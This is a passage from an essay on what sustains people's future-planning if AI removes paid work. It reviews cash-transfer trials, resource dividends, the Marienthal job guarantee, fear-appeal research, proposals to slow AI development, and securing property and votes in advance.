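The money affected people's plans more than their actions. OpenResearch, which ran the study, reports in *Key Findings* (2024) that by the end, the share planning further education was six percentage points higher among recipients than in the comparison group. The share who had studied or trained in the final year was 3.3 points higher, but the researchers tested so many outcomes that this could be due to chance. There was no clear increase in degrees. More recipients had an idea for a business, but on average they were no more likely to start one, with women and Black recipients as exceptions. By the third year, the share of Black recipients who had started or helped to start a business was nine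 points higher than among Black people in the comparison group.

Age mattered too. CBPP's *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* reports that people in their twenties worked almost two hours less a week and spent more than half of that time on education. This is encouraging because they have the most years ahead to prepare for.

A German trial had better results. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years with 1,580 who did not. The participants were also aged 21 to 40, and all lived alone when the trial began. Recipients had a stronger sense of purpose in life, by 0.25 standard deviations, and saved about a third of the money. They did not drop out of the labour force. According to a news report by KVIA, they were more likely to change jobs or enrol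 in further education. Eighteen months after the payments stopped, most of the improvement in wellbeing remained.

Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the American money had less effect because recipients shared it with a household of about three people on average, and because Germany has a stronger safety net. Both explanations are plausible, but neither trial tested them.

People with almost any view of basic income can easily find a pilot that supports it. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) counts at least 122 pilots in the United States between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomised trials with published employment results, the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but in the four largest they lowered it by 3.2 percentage points.

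None of this shows how people would use an income if they had no prospect of work. The German trial excluded people on long-term unemployment benefits. A payment that ends after three years also gives people a reason to save or train for life without it. Someone with a guaranteed income for life and no chance of a job would have less reason to do either. Chan and colleagues conclude that cash alone is "highly insufficient" because it doesn't replace the other benefits of work. But their review left out basic income trials, and the German trial is some evidence that cash can strengthen people's sense of purpose, at least when most of them also have jobs.

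### A share in what machines earn

A government could give people a share in something that makes money instead of paying them out of taxes. Alaska put part of its oil revenue into a public fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend was $1,606 in 2019. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it did not reduce employment overall, though more people worked part-time. The sociologists Sarah Cowan and Kiara Wyndham Douds found that larger payments led to more births over the next two years, particularly among disadvantaged women.

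The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina shares the profits of its casino among all its members. When the payments began, researchers were already following a group of local children, some Cherokee and some not. Randall Akee and colleagues found that in the poorest families, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of schooling by age 21. In later work they found that the payments also made children from the poorer families more likely to vote as adults, but did not change how often their parents voted.

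These studies measured schooling, births and voting, which are much closer to building a future than hours worked. But in both places most adults could still get jobs, and extra schooling could still raise a child's pay. The casino brought jobs and paid for tribal services, which may have helped the children too.

Cash and dividends could support people even if nobody could sell their labour, but they leave people dependent on whoever pays. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of that year's Permanent Fund dividend because the state was short of money, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Although Alaskans owned the fund collectively, none had a right to a particular sum.

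### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

Marienthal is now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl. In October 2020 the regional employment service began offering a job there to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. When private employers hired participants, the service paid their full wages for three months and two-thirds for another nine. Most of the others joined a new social enterprise, where they looked after children, gardened, repaired furniture and refurbished the local museum. Taking a job was voluntary, and everyone who was offered one after the preparatory training accepted.

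Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, sorted the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people and randomly chose one from each pair to start four months earlier. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when the first had started work and the second had only begun training. The early starters averaged €1,280 a month in income, compared with €888 for the later group. They scored 0.75 for social recognition on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62, and were more active. They also had slightly more shared purpose and a slightly clearer timetable, but only 43 people answered these questions, so both differences could be due to chance.

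Like the work trial with Rohingya refugees, the programme did not make people more patient with money, though Kasy and Lehner had not expected it to do so that quickly. The programme is good evidence that a job improves an unemployed person's life now, but not that it makes them care more about the future.

The people still waiting for their jobs also rated their social status higher (0.61) than long-term unemployed people in similar towns without the scheme (0.50). Merely expecting a job may have raised their view of their own status, which would be the opposite of what happens when people believe they are no longer needed. But only about a third of the people approached in the other towns answered the survey, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

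Kasy and Lehner found no sign that the job guarantee they studied destroyed ordinary jobs or discouraged people from looking for them, a common objection to such programmes. Over three and a half years, participants spent 198 days in unsubsidised jobs, compared with 169 for similar people elsewhere. Including benefits, the programme cost €1,092 per person per month, against €850 for unemployed people in other towns.

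### Work that nobody needs

The organisers in Gramatneusiedl made sure the jobs were useful. If machines could do all those jobs better for almost nothing, a job guarantee would pay people for work they knew was unnecessary.

There is some evidence that people dislike work that seems pointless. In *Man's Search for Meaning* (2008), Dan Ariely and colleagues paid people to build Lego figures, using the same pay scale for everyone, with less for each additional figure. The experimenter left some participants' finished figures on the desk, but took other participants' figures apart in front of them while they built the next. The first group built 10.6 figures on average before stopping, and the second built 7.2.

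We can learn little from a session with Lego about how someone would feel after ten years in a pointless job. Such a job could still give people company, a timetable and a respectable answer when asked what they do. Many citizens of Gulf states seem satisfied with undemanding government posts. But young people there often stay unemployed while they wait for one, instead of taking a private-sector job. So guaranteed jobs could themselves discourage people from preparing for other work.

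A better choice might be work where it matters that a person does it. In 1996, the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a "participation income" for people who had jobs, studied, volunteered or cared for someone. This would reward people for being needed by someone, and it could work even if the economy no longer needed anyone's labour, as long as children, patients and neighbours still wanted human company.

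But officials would have to decide what counted as taking part and check that people did it. A daughter who had to log her hours at her father's bedside might start to feel like an employee. Caring isn't always good for the carer, either. In the studies that Chan and colleagues review, grandparents who sometimes looked after grandchildren tended to have better mental health, but the main carers were under more stress, so paying people for care would be unkind if it left them unable to refuse the work.

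### Whether warnings help

Someone who warns of mass redundancy may hope, as Wiener did, to provoke people into acting. Research on frightening messages suggests that this can work if people also know what to do. In a 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students leaflets about the dangers of tetanus. Some also received a map showing the campus clinic and help planning when to go. About 28% of them got vaccinated, compared with about 3% of those who only read the warning.

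Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) pooled the results of experiments with more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages usually did change attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The messages worked better when they included a statement that people were able to do what was recommended, and when the recommended action was done once rather than repeatedly. The researchers found no conditions in which such messages backfired.

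That is reassuring about warnings in general, but a warning about AI is harder to act on than one about tetanus, because retraining takes years and nobody can promise that a particular course will keep someone employable. This may help explain why bad news about automation, given as a number without advice, did not make the American workers in Golin and Rauh's experiment any more likely to plan to retrain.

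Telling people that nothing can be done might instead lead them to accept the change. Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons (2012) told people about a plan to lower speed limits in cities. Those who read that the change was certain liked it more than a comparison group did, while those who read that it might still not happen liked it less. People seem to accept a restriction when they can't avoid it and resist it when they might be able to. If the same is true of AI, a company leader who calls mass redundancy inevitable will probably meet less opposition than one who calls it likely.

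People can accept that the economy no longer needs their work without giving up on the future. Accepting this could lead them to stop training, which drives the redundancy loop, but it might also make it easier to plan a life without paid work. I know of no experiment that has tested which of these happens.

In *Work Quake*, a collection of expert essays from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, James Hutson of Lindenwood University estimates that about 30% of people see AI as a threat to their identity and purpose and refuse to retrain. He wants governments and the media to counter frightening stories with believable examples of people who have adapted. His figure is rough, and people who refuse to learn about AI may be building a different kind of future. He also points out that many workers can't afford to retrain while paying their bills, so examples would do little for them without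 money.

Encouragement can also mislead people. If machines will soon undercut them at every task, stories about successful retraining will lead them to waste their savings on courses. An honest message would then have to be about what people can do with their lives without paid work.

### Worth that does not depend on output

In an American poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67% of respondents said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Anyone who believes this and then loses all chance of a job will find it hard to keep their self-respect, even with a good income.

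Religions have long taught that a person's worth doesn't depend on economic usefulness. In Catholic teaching, people have dignity because God made them, regardless of what they produce. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), a letter setting out the Church's teaching on AI, Pope Leo XIV rejects an "anti-human vision" that treats a full life as a matter of "having more".

But the encyclical still relies heavily on the dignity of work. *Magnifica Humanitas*, a critical essay in Catholic Stand, argues that when Leo turns to labour he falls back on the value of work, fair pay and the problem of unemployment. Papal letters raised the same concerns in 1891 and 1981, when the economy clearly needed workers. They are still good reasons to treat workers well, but they offer less to someone whose work nobody will buy.

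Arguments about dignity may persuade few people who don't already believe them. A change in official status might do more. Unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they still had no job. A government could try to extend this effect by lowering the pension age, or by giving adults of any age a respected status that didn't require a job. Such a status might not work for a twenty-year-old, because people tend to think pensioners have earned their rest.

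Basing human worth on something other than economic output could help even if the economy no longer needed anyone's work. It is also the most direct response to the loop. But no experiment has yet shown that making this argument keeps people studying or raising children. The argument could also suit a government that wanted to cut people's incomes, since telling people they have dignity is cheaper than supporting them.

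### More time

In an occupation with 100,000 workers spread evenly over forty-year careers, about 2,500 retire each year. If machines take over 2,500 jobs a year, employers don't have to dismiss anyone. If machines take over 20,000 a year, the occupation disappears in five years. Only 12,500 workers will have retired by then, and the other 87,500 will have to find other work.

A slower transition also makes retraining more worthwhile. Suppose a course costs $20,000 and raises a person's pay by $8,000 a year. The person loses $4,000 if a machine overtakes the new skill after two years, but gains $20,000 if that takes five. The same person could sensibly refuse the course in the first case and take it in the second, so a slower transition could weaken the redundancy loop without changing anyone's character.

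Norms also take time to change. Children who grow up knowing that few adults have jobs may not feel ashamed of not having one, and schools would have a chance to prepare them for a different sort of life.

Governments could slow the change by limiting AI development, as the "Pacing the Frontier" letter would help them do, or by taxing the use of AI. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), the economists Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles conclude that it can be right to tax robots while workers who are too old to change occupation are still in the labour force. The tax should fall to zero once those workers retire, because younger people can choose work that robots don't do. A temporary payment to firms that keep their teams, as in the Reverse Big Push model, could also preserve jobs for a time. Both the tax and the payment assume that people are still worth employing for some work.

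Slowing AI development would also delay its benefits. If AI would discover a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, a two-year delay would mean 200,000 more deaths. A country that slowed down alone might also lose business to others and end up buying its machines from them.

A slow transition may not be better for everyone. In the occupation with 100,000 workers, losing 2,500 jobs a year spares the existing staff only if employers stop hiring beginners, so the losses fall entirely on young people. Spreading the change over forty years would also prolong the period in which a minority is out of work and ashamed of it. Slowing down therefore works best when combined with an income and some entry-level jobs. If redundancy is eventually complete, slowing down can only postpone it.

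### Bargaining while work still matters

If people wait until machines have replaced them to ask for an income, they may have nothing to offer or withhold. This is the case for settling who owns the machines, and who can vote on the income from them, before most people lose their bargaining power.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give a similar explanation of why European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century. When unrest threatened, an elite could promise to share its wealth, but people had good reason to doubt it would keep the promise once the unrest ended. Votes were harder to take back, so extending them made the promise believable. On this view, a permanent say in decisions is worth more than a generous payment that somebody else controls.

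There are several proposals for securing people's position in advance:

- **Property:** a public fund could buy shares in AI companies for everyone, or each citizen could own some directly. *Magnifica Humanitas* supports the general aim. According to EZA, a European network of workers' organisations, it says that patents, algorithms, platforms and data must be universal goods.
- **Income:** under the "windfall clause" that Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, an AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of any truly enormous profits, such as those above 1% of the world's output. Companies might agree now because they do not expect to earn so much.
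- **Votes:** Tom Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, recommend building AI systems that refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. Military AI that obeyed the law instead of one leader could partly replace the protection that people now get from soldiers who refuse to fire on them.

People with their own resources can more easily refuse bad treatment. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that financial independence helps women leave unhappy marriages without making happily married women more likely to divorce. Citizens can't leave a government as easily, but those who own shares outright are harder to threaten than those who depend on a monthly payment.

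Shares still depend on courts to protect them, and a government with automated police could ignore the courts. Voters can also disagree about what to protect, so a vote lets people contest how money is spent but doesn't guarantee them a payment. In 2018 Alaskans elected Mike Dunleavy governor after he promised to restore the full dividend, which would have been about $3,000 the next year. The legislature approved roughly half of that, because the rest would have meant deeper cuts to schools and other services.

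Property and political rights are among the few remedies that could still work if the economy no longer needed any human labour, but they are also the hardest to obtain once that has happened. The other lasting remedies partly depend on them. A basic income, a care programme or a school for children who will never have jobs could all continue then, but only if the people who benefit can stop others from closing them.
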